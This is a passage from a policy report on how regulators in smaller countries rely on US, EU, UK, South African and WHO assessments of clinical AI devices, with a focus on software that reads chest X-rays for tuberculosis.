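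Other regulators now rely on Singapore. Thailand's agency started with pilots on a small number of products, extended reliance to whole classes of devices, and recently made an arrangement with Singapore that includes oversight after sale.

This is the authorities' own account, and Singapore is a rich country that could afford to keep reviewing products while it learned. Even so, it suggests that reliance can build reviewers' skills if they still do part of the review, because they get practice that checking certificates alone would not give them.

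The regulators at the workshop agreed that reliance was least developed for oversight after sale and for changes to approved devices. APACMed reports that they also saw these as the most critical areas. Participants warned that a device could start out the same in two markets and then diverge as the manufacturer changed it in one of them. Clinical AI is particularly exposed to this because software is easier to change than most devices.

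### The UK's plan for AI software

The first version of the UK's reliance plan, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) drew up before the change of government in 2024, treated AI differently from other devices. MHRA's *Statement of policy intent* describes four routes for devices approved in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United States. Makers of the lowest-risk devices would only have to register them, but AI software could use only the most demanding route, however low its risk. MHRA would look at the data used to train and test the software, the checks on how it had been put into operation, and any plan agreed in advance for changing it.

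MHRA also planned to exclude several kinds of product, including software that had entered the US market through the 510(k) route, which rests on similarity to a device already on sale. It would also have excluded any product that one of the four jurisdictions had itself let in by recognition, which would have prevented chains in which nobody had done a full review.

The UK government's *Response to international reliance, UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* reports that the consultation ended in January 2025 and drew 287 responses. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government relaxed the plan in July 2025, deciding to admit 510(k) software and drop one of the four routes. MHRA (2026) said in March that it expected the new rules to come into force in 2027.

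On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced plans to extend Great Britain's recognition of devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reports that devices complying with current EU regulations would stay on the British market without a time limit or an extra British review before sale. Parliament still has to approve the change. Law (2026), in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, notes that the change effectively shelves plans to require a separate UK mark by 2030.

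MHRA would presumably accept AI software certified under the EU regulations without looking at its training data, but might still examine a similar tool approved in Canada. The difference would owe more to trade and history than to risk. Smaller countries that rely on the UK, which is on WHO's interim list, could then believe they were using a British assessment when the only assessment was European.

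A small agency may find the abandoned version a more useful model. It lists what a regulator with AI experience thought worth reading even after another regulator had approved a product, and it is short enough for a few trained people to work through.

### South Africa's route for devices

South Africa has published a general reliance guideline for devices and specific requirements for AI, although it does not yet register devices. Regulations from 2016 provide for registration, but the regulator, SAHPRA, has not yet called up any devices for it. For now, SAHPRA licenses the companies that make, import or distribute devices, and each licence includes a list of the company's devices.

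SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (25 February 2026) applies reliance to nearly all of the agency's work on devices, including company licences, product registration, clinical trials, quality audits, surveillance after sale, and imports for donation or demonstration. SAHPRA may still ask for more information in any of these areas.

A SAHPRA guideline of the same name, dated 5 November 2025, has much the same scope and explains the mechanics. SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2025) gives four pathways:

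- Abridged review, for devices already approved by a recognised authority, a WHO Listed Authority, WHO's prequalification programme or the African continental procedure.
- Recognition, which for registration means accepting the result of an MDSAP audit. SAHPRA is an affiliate of that programme.
- Work-sharing, in which one agency reviews the application, another checks that review, and they settle the report together.
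- Verification, in which staff check that the dossier matches what the reference authority approved, without evaluating it again.

Staff would check on every pathway that the device is the same as the one the reference authority approved. The manufacturer has to confirm this and supply the documents it gave that authority. A device with no prior approval from a recognised authority would go through a full evaluation. The November guideline excludes Class A devices, the lowest-risk group, unless they are sterile or have a measuring function.

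SAHPRA already applies some reliance to company licences. It uses auditors it recognises to confirm that a company meets ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. For classes C and D, the two highest risk classes, it also checks product information against the version approved abroad.

### What South Africa asks of AI devices

SAHPRA issued *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* to companies in September 2025. SAHPRA drew on frameworks from IMDRF, WHO and several foreign regulators, and took comments from organisations including PATH, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Roche and Apple. The document applies the ordinary risk classes. Software that drives or influences clinical decisions will probably be in class C or D if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient. The company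 proposes a class and gives its reasons, and SAHPRA makes the final decision.

| What SAHPRA asks for | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Evidence of compliance with ISO 13485, including controls on software design |
| Technical file | The algorithm's purpose, logic, inputs and outputs; risk analysis; test results; cybersecurity; any plan for future changes |
| Clinical evidence | Performance in relevant patients and settings, bias, and known limitations |
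| Prior approval (classes C and D) | Approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or WHO prequalification |

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) requires a prior approval to be submitted with the reference authority's basis for granting it. SAHPRA will take the approval into account in its own evaluation and may impose further requirements to make sure that a tool suits local conditions.

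SAHPRA requires a company whose tool was trained on foreign data to address whether the tool performs equally well on South African patients, but it does not require a local study. It sets no minimum number of local patients and no margin within which the results must agree. If there are gaps in the data, the company must justify them and reduce the risk, for example through a warning on the label or a commitment to collect data after the tool is sold. A company could therefore meet the requirements with a good argument and a monitoring plan.

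This is a reasonable compromise for an agency that is still building its capacity. A strict demand for local trials might keep useful tools out of the country or lead people to use them without authorisation. But the compromise depends heavily on SAHPRA having staff who can tell a good argument from a weak one. Without them, the agency will in practice follow the prior approval.

Requiring prior approval also means that a South African company that develops a class C tool for TB would first have to get it approved abroad, possibly by an agency in a country with little TB, or prequalified by WHO. This comes close to making reliance the only route to market, which IMDRF advises against. Under the November 2025 reliance guideline, devices without prior approval go through a full evaluation instead. SAHPRA will have to settle which rule applies to AI when registration begins.

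SAHPRA also addresses generative AI, such as chatbots that answer clinical questions. It considers a general-purpose language model a medical device once someone adapts it to a medical purpose, and giving it suitable instructions can be enough. According to SAHPRA, such products are hard to approve because the same question can produce different answers, developers rarely disclose their training data, and no test can cover every possible response. For now, it classifies these tools by the harm they could do and applies the same requirements as to other AI. A company that cannot meet a requirement should ask whether the best available information is acceptable.

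The variable answers of chatbots are a particular problem for a relying authority. A foreign assessment of a tool that scores X-rays contains figures that a small agency can compare with its own, but an assessment of a chatbot may contain results on questions that local nurses would never ask, in a language their patients do not speak.

### Regional work in Africa

Other African agencies have written reliance rules. SAHPRA's November 2025 guideline refers to documents from Botswana, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania. Botswana's document is about medical devices and Tanzania's is about medicines, so a company selling an AI tool in both countries cannot assume that both have the same reliance route.

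The African Medical Devices Forum, a network of device regulators, works on common approaches. Sillo and Prat report that it developed guidance on authorising devices for mothers, newborns and children, which the steering committee of the continent's harmonisation programme endorsed in June 2023. With help from Tanzania's regulator, the Forum planned training in assessing a device's technical documents, the skill needed for abridged review.

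WHO also has a procedure that lets national regulators use its emergency listing of mpox tests, and SAHPRA's November 2025 guideline accepts such listings as grounds for an abridged review. This works because an mpox test targets the same virus in every country, although the quality of samples and storage can vary. AI tools have a less stable target, since the same disease can look different on X-rays from different groups of patients.

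### When a tool approved abroad fails

Suppose a company sells TB detection software in South Africa based on an EU certificate. In the study behind the certificate, the software flagged 90% of patients with TB, and the importer tells SAHPRA that it should do as well on local patients. But many patients in the clinics that buy it also have HIV, which can make TB harder to see on an X-ray, and the software flags only 70% of TB cases there. If 1,000 of 10,000 people screened have TB, it misses 300 of them instead of 100.

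As the relying authority, SAHPRA is accountable for the decision to allow the product. The European body that issued the certificate is responsible for its own assessment, which may have been correct for the patients it considered. That body may not know that SAHPRA used its assessment. If SAHPRA had instead picked a reference authority from WHO's interim list, WHO would not share responsibility, because its notice makes whoever uses the list responsible and excludes any liability for damage.

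SAHPRA also expects manufacturers to check real-world performance against their claims, report incidents and correct problems. If the company had evidence that the program did worse in people with HIV and withheld it, the company is mainly at fault. If it disclosed the weakness and SAHPRA accepted a line on the label as sufficient, SAHPRA has to defend that judgement. If a clinic raised the threshold to save on laboratory tests, the extra missed patients may have nothing to do with either approval.

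Abridged review and recognition can be told apart by what is in the agency's file. After an abridged review, the file should contain the company's statement about local patients and the assessor's reasons for accepting it. After recognition, it may contain little more than a certificate, so the agency would be accountable for a decision without having its own reasons for it.

SAHPRA can order corrections, add conditions, or suspend or revoke the authorisation without waiting for European authorities to act. Legal remedies for patients are a separate matter, so IMDRF includes product liability and consumer protection law among the factors to compare before choosing a reference authority.

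Rules are easiest to enforce against a person or company in the country. South Africa requires importers to hold a licence, and the UK's original plan required every device to have a responsible person in the UK, named on the label. In a country with neither rule, clinics may use a program that runs on a foreign server, with no local company to hold accountable.

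## What a stronger agency's approval of an AI tool establishes

To defend its decision on a tool that missed TB patients, South Africa's regulator would need to know what the foreign approval had covered. Makers of AI tools are most likely to present American or European approvals. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) describes US clearance as a de facto passport for selling AI devices abroad, including in countries with weaker regulators. How useful that clearance is to an importing country depends partly on whether the assessors considered the use that country has in mind, and partly on how much of the assessment its regulator can read.

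### The US routes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the United States by three main routes:

- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of US law. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one.
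- De Novo, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later makers can then use it as a predicate.
- Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Nearly all AI tools authorised by the FDA take the 510(k) route. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 and counted 877 clearances under 510(k), 22 De Novo authorisations and two premarket approvals.

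For a 510(k) clearance, the maker of an X-ray tool would typically run the software on stored images with known diagnoses and show that it performs about as well as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the route does not require a trial in patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that many predicates had little clinical testing themselves, so a gap in one tool's evidence can pass to every later tool compared with it. According to Windecker and colleagues, US rules even allow a maker to choose a predicate that has been voluntarily recalled. A relying authority should therefore find out what the predicate was and how it was tested.

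### Certification in the EU

No EU agency authorises AI devices. The maker declares that its product complies with the Medical Device Regulation and puts a CE mark on it. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body must first certify the product. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national authorities designate for this work and that charge the maker for it. They audit the maker's quality management system and examine the product's technical file, which includes a clinical evaluation setting out the evidence that the device works for its intended use.

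How much of the file a notified body reads depends on the device's risk class. For most software in the two middle classes, IIa and IIb, it may examine the files of only a representative sample of products. A company that sells five X-ray tools could therefore hold a certificate that covers a tool whose file no outsider has read. A small regulator can ask the company whether the product under review was in the sample.

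A relying agency should also check which law the CE mark was issued under. The EU is letting some older products stay on sale until the end of 2028 under its previous directive, which allowed makers of much diagnostic software to certify their own products. The newer regulation is stricter. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that the number of new AI radiology products on the European market fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. They attributed the drop to a saturated market and the tougher requirements.

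### What studies of cleared tools have found

The FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026, 163 more than a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In the most recent study of the evidence behind these devices, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials and publications on the 1,357 authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial. Only three trials measured whether patients did better, for example by living longer or having fewer serious complications. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind.

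These figures understate how much testing makers do, because a study on stored X-rays would not usually appear in a trial register. Windecker and colleagues counted any clinical performance study mentioned in the FDA's public documents, and found one for 505 of 903 devices. The documents stated that there was no such study for 218 devices and did not mention the matter for the other 180. Among the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The documents did not give the design of the rest. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found clinical testing for 208 of 717 radiology devices, or 29%.

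For a tool that scores X-rays, the lack of trials is probably a smaller problem than the lack of information about the patients studied. A retrospective study can measure sensitivity and specificity quite well if the images come from the right patients, so a regulator needs to know who those patients were. Makers seldom publish that. The lowest figure in the table below, on race and ethnicity, comes from an earlier review cited in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026). The figure on study locations comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

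| What the public documents reported | Devices examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy results by sex (Windecker and colleagues) | 505 with a clinical study | 29% |
| Accuracy results by age group (Windecker and colleagues) | 505 with a clinical study | 23% |
| Where the study took place (*Benefit-Risk Reporting*) | 691 listed up to 2023 | 18% |
| Race or ethnicity of the test patients (review cited by Salih and colleagues) | 692 | 3.6% |

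Of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 23 took place only in the United States and ten in several countries. None took place solely in one country outside the United States. A regulator in Malawi can therefore expect to find very few public results from patients like those in Malawi.

Reporting has improved in some areas. Salih and colleagues checked FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six qualities, including fairness between groups of patients and performance at more than one site. The share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. But the researchers had already excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries for containing no relevant evidence, and 128 of the remaining 519 had no evidence on any of the six qualities. If the excluded summaries are also counted as having none, the share of all summaries without evidence on any of the six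 is about 65%.

All of these studies examined what the FDA and the makers publish. FDA reviewers also see confidential test reports, and a published summary can leave out a test that they read closely. The studies are therefore strong evidence that outsiders have poor access to information about testing, but weaker evidence that the testing was poor.

### Recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. Makers began 79 of these events within a year of the device's clearance. That share probably overstates how early faults appear, because many of the devices had not been on sale long enough to have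 a late recall.

Devices without clinical testing seem to be recalled more often, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly earlier list with 43 recalls among 903 devices. They found a recall rate of 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. After adjusting for other device features, they estimated that devices whose documents did not mention whether there had been a study had 1.4 times the recall risk of devices with one, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 3.5.

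Hardware may explain some of the raw gap. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of devices that are software alone, such as a program that runs on a clinic's laptop.

A low recall rate can mean that a tool has few faults or that few people notice them. A program that misses TB in patients with HIV still produces a score for every X-ray, so the clinic discovers the missed cases only by comparing scores with laboratory results. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. Still, checking a product in the FDA's recall database takes a few minutes, so an agency with two device staff could do it for every application.

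### The use that the assessors examined

Software can be far riskier in a role that its approval does not cover. Some tools sort a hospital's X-rays so that the radiologist sees the most suspicious ones first. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) lists one such product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, among those certified in the EU. If a sorting tool has a sensitivity of 90% for TB, it misses about ten of every 100 patients with the disease. In the hospital, those ten wait longer, but the radiologist still reads their X-rays. A rural clinic using the tool without a radiologist would send them home.

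The assessors who approved the tool for sorting X-rays had no reason to ask whether missing ten patients in 100 was acceptable, because the radiologist was there to catch them. They also did not have to consider what a nurse would do with a borderline score, or whether the district laboratory could cope with the false alarms.

Tools that assist a radiologist raise a similar problem. If the maker measured how accurately radiologists work with the software, the results partly reflect the radiologists' skill in overruling it. Sivakumar and colleagues found that makers had tested only 56 of 717 radiology devices with a human operator, so most of the available results describe the software alone. Those results are more relevant to a clinic without a radiologist, but the FDA accepted them for a use in which a radiologist makes the diagnosis. It did not decide that they were good enough to support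 use without one.

Some makers rule out unsupervised use of their tools. SenseCare Chest DR Pro, a chest X-ray tool from the Chinese company SenseTime, is listed in EUDAMED, the EU's public device database. Fehr and colleagues found a warning in its entry that the product should not be used on its own for diagnosis and that a qualified professional should give the final result. A regulator that cited the CE mark to let nurses act on the tool's output would be going against the maker's conditions.

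Even the wording of a product's intended use can be hard to get. *How AI should be used in radiology* reports that companies were asked in 2022 to submit or confirm the intended use statements for 203 AI products with CE marks, and that they did not reply for 46 of them.

### What a small regulator can read

The US system is the more open of the two. Anyone can download a summary for most cleared devices that gives the intended use, the predicate and an outline of the tests. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, note that these are among the few regulatory texts that outsiders can routinely read. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give a reader little to assess. The FDA also publishes longer decision summaries, but Ren and colleagues found them for only 46 of 903 AI devices.

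In the EU, the evidence that makers file for certification is confidential. The law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest risk class, which include few AI tools. In January 2023, Fehr and colleagues searched company websites, open-access papers and EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, for information on 14 class IIb radiology products, including the Dutch TB detection tool CAD4TB. They scored the information they found on each product using 55 questions, and the median score was 29% of the maximum. Only four of the products were in EUDAMED, where registration was voluntary at the time, and no entry described how the maker had developed or tested the product. The EU has since made registration compulsory for new devices, so the database should now hold more products, though not the assessments.

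Published papers provide some evidence beyond the approval itself. Antonissen and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 CE-certified radiology products in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Of the papers added since 2020, 45% were independent of the product's manufacturer, and about one in ten used data from more than one country.

| Document | Who can read it | What it contains |
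|---|---|---|
| FDA public summary | Anyone | Intended use, predicate, outline of tests |
| Maker's application to the FDA | The FDA and the maker | Full test reports |
| Notified body's assessment report | The notified body, the maker and EU authorities | Judgement of the technical file and clinical evaluation |
| Certificate of free sale | Whoever the maker shows it to | Confirmation that the maker may sell the product in the issuing country |

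The maker has copies of the two confidential documents, so a small regulator does not need an agreement with the FDA or a notified body to see them. It can require the maker to submit them as a condition of registration, much as South Africa asks for the reference authority's reasons. A company may refuse if the market is too small to justify the effort, but refusing would be harder if a group of countries asked for the same documents.

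Without such a condition, the regulator may receive only a certificate of free sale, which importing countries often request. In the EU, the member state where the maker or its representative is based issues it, and in the US the FDA issues the equivalent. In the certificate, an official confirms that the maker may legally sell the product in that market, but it contains no test results. The FDA also issues certificates for devices that makers may export but not sell in the United States, so an FDA certificate does not prove that the FDA cleared the product.

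### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act was due to make certification more informative from August 2027, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the change for medical devices to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act classes as high-risk any AI device that needs a notified body, and adds to the duties in device law. Makers will have to use training and test data that suit the people and places the tool is meant for, keep records of how the system runs, allow for human oversight, and inform users about the system's accuracy and limits.

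Notified bodies still have to review AI tools under device law despite the delay to the AI Act's duties. But until August 2028, a relying authority cannot assume that anyone has checked a tool against the Act. Tools that go on sale before that date have to meet the new duties only if their makers later change the design significantly. A country that registers a CE-marked tool in 2027 may therefore never get the extra documentation the Act requires.

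Countries that rely on another agency's approval probably lose more in access than in relevance. The EU AI Act requires data suited to the places where the maker intends people to use the system. A maker that names only European hospitals could therefore comply fully without any X-rays from Africa.

### Tools with no approval to rely on

Some clinical AI receives no US assessment. In 2016 Congress took certain decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must give health professionals recommendations whose basis they can check for themselves. It must also not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. X-ray tools therefore still need FDA authorisation, while a program that suggests treatments from a patient's notes may not.

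In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The day after the revision, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as reported in JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Any small agency whose rules cite the withdrawn guidance should check whether those rules still make sense.

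The US exemption depends on a professional who can judge the software's reasoning. A doctor in Boston can look up why a program recommends an antibiotic and decide against it. A community health worker with a few weeks of training often cannot, so the same program may need a review in the worker's country even though it needed none in the United States. South Africa would probably put it in a high risk class and ask for prior approval from another regulator, and the maker would have no US approval to submit. The maker might have to go to an EU notified body first, because EU law has no matching exemption.

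Software used without regulatory review can fail badly. The Epic sepsis model, a warning system that US hospitals used without FDA clearance, missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. It also raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients (Abulibdeh et al.).

General chatbots are even further from any approval. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The FDA does not oversee commercial chatbots, even though people ask them for medical advice. A few companies with generative tools have an FDA "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review, or a place in TEMPO, a pilot that lets them collect real-world data without prior authorisation. A company could truthfully mention either in a sales brochure abroad, and a regulator might mistake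 it for approval.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and changes no policy. MedTech Dive reports that one idea is to test such products somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with exams and supervised practice. Another is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could work for the FDA if it receives the monitoring data, but a country that relied only on the initial authorisation would have less evidence than before.

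### Why an approval is still worth having

A US or EU approval establishes that an identifiable company makes the product, has stated what it is for, and has shown an outside body at least some evidence. The company also has a legal duty to report serious problems, at least where the product is approved. This is useful to a small regulator, because an agency with no device assessors could not establish any of it quickly on its own.

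The available evidence suggests that approved products also have a fairly good record. Lee and colleagues estimated that 92% of AI devices go five years without a recall. Windecker and colleagues found that many of the accuracy figures makers published exceeded 0.80, but only about a third of the 505 devices with clinical studies had published sensitivity or specificity, and makers with poor results have less reason to publish. Published evidence also tends to grow as products age. Among 85 European products that Antonissen and colleagues followed from 2020 to 2023, the share with a peer-reviewed paper rose from 39% to 81%.

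Requiring an approval is clearly better than no check at all, which is often the alternative with donated software. The danger is that officials will treat approval as sufficient and skip a local test they had the means to run. Approvals are more useful for deciding which tools an agency's limited staff should examine. An agency with ten X-ray tools on offer and enough staff to examine two could first drop any that no competent body has assessed, then drop those whose approved use requires a radiologist its clinics do not have, and ask the remaining companies for their full assessment reports.

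## WHO's assessment of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis

WHO has assessed TB detection software for the use that poorer countries need most, in which the program replaces the person who would read the X-ray. US and European assessors mostly examine X-ray tools that will work alongside a radiologist. WHO's assessment makes TB detection software the closest counterpart in clinical AI to a prequalified medicine. WHO recommended the software as a class in 2021, named six products that met its standards in 2025, and opened a prequalification pilot in 2026. A company can cite any of these decisions in its marketing, so a regulator needs to know what WHO decided each time.

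### The 2021 recommendation

WHO (2021) recommended that programmes may use the software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends TB screening. The recommendation is conditional, which in WHO guidelines means that the right choice depends on local circumstances. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's expert panel considered two uses separately. Screening looks for TB among people who have not come for care, as in a door-to-door campaign. Triage sorts people who arrive at a health facility with symptoms or risk factors into those who need a TB test and those who probably have something else. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives a typical prevalence of under 5% for screening and 10% to 20% for triage. Screening also finds more people with early disease, whose X-rays can look different,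 so the same threshold may not detect the same share of cases in both uses.

WHO wanted evaluators to measure accuracy by running the software on a standard set of X-rays with known diagnoses, taken from the kind of population in which programmes would use it. The makers could not have access to the set, because they could then train their software on the test images. WHO found three independent evaluations of this kind for each use. They covered every product that had a CE mark by January 2020: CAD4TB from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, Lunit Insight CXR from South Korea, and qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai. The panel saw the results without the brand names.

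For each program, the threshold was the score at which it detected 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB. WHO compared the program's specificity at that score with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies. Methodological problems prevented WHO from combining the studies, so the panel received separate ranges of results for software and human readers. The ranges overlapped substantially, and the panel concluded that software and human readers differed little.

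Overlapping ranges are weak evidence of equal accuracy. Suppose the software's specificity ranged from 50% to 75% across settings and human readers' from 55% to 80%. The ranges would mostly overlap, but the readers' specificity could still have been five percentage points higher in every setting. To fix sensitivity at 90%, the evaluators had to know who had TB. A clinic that has just installed the software does not know this, so it cannot assume that the maker's suggested threshold will detect 90% of its patients with TB.

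The comparison may, however, understate the software's value. The panel noted that in many places general practitioners without radiology training read X-rays, and that the readers in the studies may have been more skilled. Where nobody can read X-rays, the alternatives to the software are to test only people with symptoms or to give everyone a laboratory test.

WHO limited the recommendation to plain frontal images and to lung TB that a laboratory can confirm. The recommendation does not cover children under 15, and the panel did not know whether it applies to X-rays on film. WHO also called for more evidence on how accuracy varies with HIV status, age, sex, smoking and previous TB.

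Other brands could qualify if an external validation showed that they performed no worse than the three WHO had reviewed, so buyers had to judge new brands themselves. One such buyer is the Global Drug Facility, the arm of the Stop TB Partnership that supplies TB products to national programmes. According to *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*, its catalogue included two programs in September 2021, CAD4TB and InferRead DR Chest. InferRead, made by the Chinese company Infervision, was not among the three WHO had reviewed. It had a CE mark and may have been good enough, but a country would have been wrong to take its listing as proof of a WHO review.

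### Six products on an independent platform

By 2024 the makers had released new versions of all three products, and many other brands were on the market. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND), based in Geneva, tested the software on its own validation platform, and a WHO advisory group on TB diagnostics reviewed the results in January 2025. In June WHO announced that six products had met its standards for people aged 15 and over, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), from the European AIDS Treatment Group, a patient organisation. The six include CAD4TB and the Indian company DeepTek's Genki, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026).

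*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND's platform of anonymous chest X-rays, most of them from low- and middle-income countries. One of the paper's authors works at WHO. Each image comes with clinical information and reference diagnoses from laboratory tests and expert readers. A laboratory result is the better reference for a TB tool, because a program that agreed with a radiologist on every image would also share the radiologist's mistakes.

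FIND's independent platform also tests every product on images that its maker did not select, which keeps companies from choosing flattering data. Makers' own test sets often contain a higher share of people with TB than a real screening programme would, and they may contain fewer of the ambiguous images that cause errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that figures from such sets can overstate accuracy.

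WHO published the results in a policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025). More than 50 pages of it are FIND's report, which has separate chapters of results for screening in the community and in health facilities. FIND's report is public, unlike a notified body's report. DeepTek (2025) states that its product met the standards in both settings. For any other product, a regulator should check which setting the result covers.

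A list of products that passed also does not show how they differ. Two products on the list might both detect 90% of TB cases, but with a specificity of 75% for one and 65% for the other. In a campaign that screens 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, the less specific product would flag 990 more people without TB for laboratory tests. A regulator or TB programme therefore needs accuracy figures for each product.

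The word "approves" in the announcement's title can also mislead, because WHO's finding does not authorise anyone to sell the software. The policy statement includes WHO's usual disclaimer that naming a product does not mean WHO prefers it to similar unnamed products. A product may be unnamed because it did not meet WHO's standard or because its maker never applied.

At least one country has retested one of the six brands. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports an evaluation of CAD4TB 7 on X-rays from the Thai population, done at the request of the health ministry's TB division. The college also examined how well the program detects other chest abnormalities, which WHO's panel had no data on in 2021. Many of the countries that most need the software have no college of radiologists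 to do this work.

### The draft specification for prequalification

The 2025 assessment was about accuracy. Prequalification also covers the company, the engineering of the software and the instructions for users. WHO set out its requirements in *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software*, a draft dated 9 February 2024. WHO does not appear to have published a final version, so the requirements in the pilot may differ from the draft.

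The draft applies only to software that replaces a human reader, not to software that assists one, however accurate. This would exclude the Chinese tool whose maker warns that a qualified professional must give the final result. WHO expects the software to replace only the radiologist's decision. Trained radiographers still have to take the X-ray, judge its quality and notice foreign bodies or implants that could cause the program to make errors. A clinic where an untrained assistant operates the machine would not meet the conditions WHO intends.

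The table sets some of the draft's requirements against the four conditions of reliance.

| Condition | What the maker has to supply |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A statement of intended use that matches the 2021 recommendation, including the age limit and the replacement of human readers |
| Sameness | The algorithm's version and release date; proof of marketing authorisation for that same version; a history of earlier versions and the reason for each change |
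| Transfer | Test data from at least two WHO regions; a comparison with at least three radiologists; the heat, humidity, power supply and internet connection the product needs |
| Access | A list of countries where the product is on sale, with incidents, recalls and inspection reports |

A manufacturer may submit studies of an older version of its software if it explains why later changes do not affect the results. It must also disclose unresolved bugs and describe how the software is protected against cyberattacks. WHO accepts documents such as CE certificates, FDA 510(k) summaries and MDSAP audit certificates as evidence of quality management and regulatory authorisation. Prequalification would therefore depend partly on approvals that a small regulator might otherwise consult directly, but WHO also asks for evidence on a use that those approvals often do not cover.

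The rule on regions is fairly loose. India and the Philippines are in different WHO regions, so the rule alone would let a maker submit X-rays from those two countries and none from Africa, where HIV is much more common among TB patients. FIND's images may fill this gap, but an African regulator should check that they do.

### How much a sample can show

WHO's draft sets minimum sample sizes for two kinds of study. In one, the maker assembles at least 760 people with TB and more than 1,500 without. In the other, the maker tests more than 15,350 people from a screening population in which 2% have TB, which yields about 307 cases.

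The margin of error on a percentage depends on the number of people behind it. For a 95% confidence interval, it is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the measured share and n the number of people. If a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the two designs give these margins:

| Study | People with TB | Margin on sensitivity | People without TB | Margin on specificity |
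|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected cases and controls | 760 | ±2.1 points | 1,500 | ±2.3 points |
| Screening population | 307 | ±3.4 points | 15,043 | ±0.7 points |

The study of selected cases is much cheaper and measures sensitivity more precisely. But the screening study includes the early and unclear cases that occur in a real programme, and its specificity estimate better predicts how many laboratory tests the programme will need.

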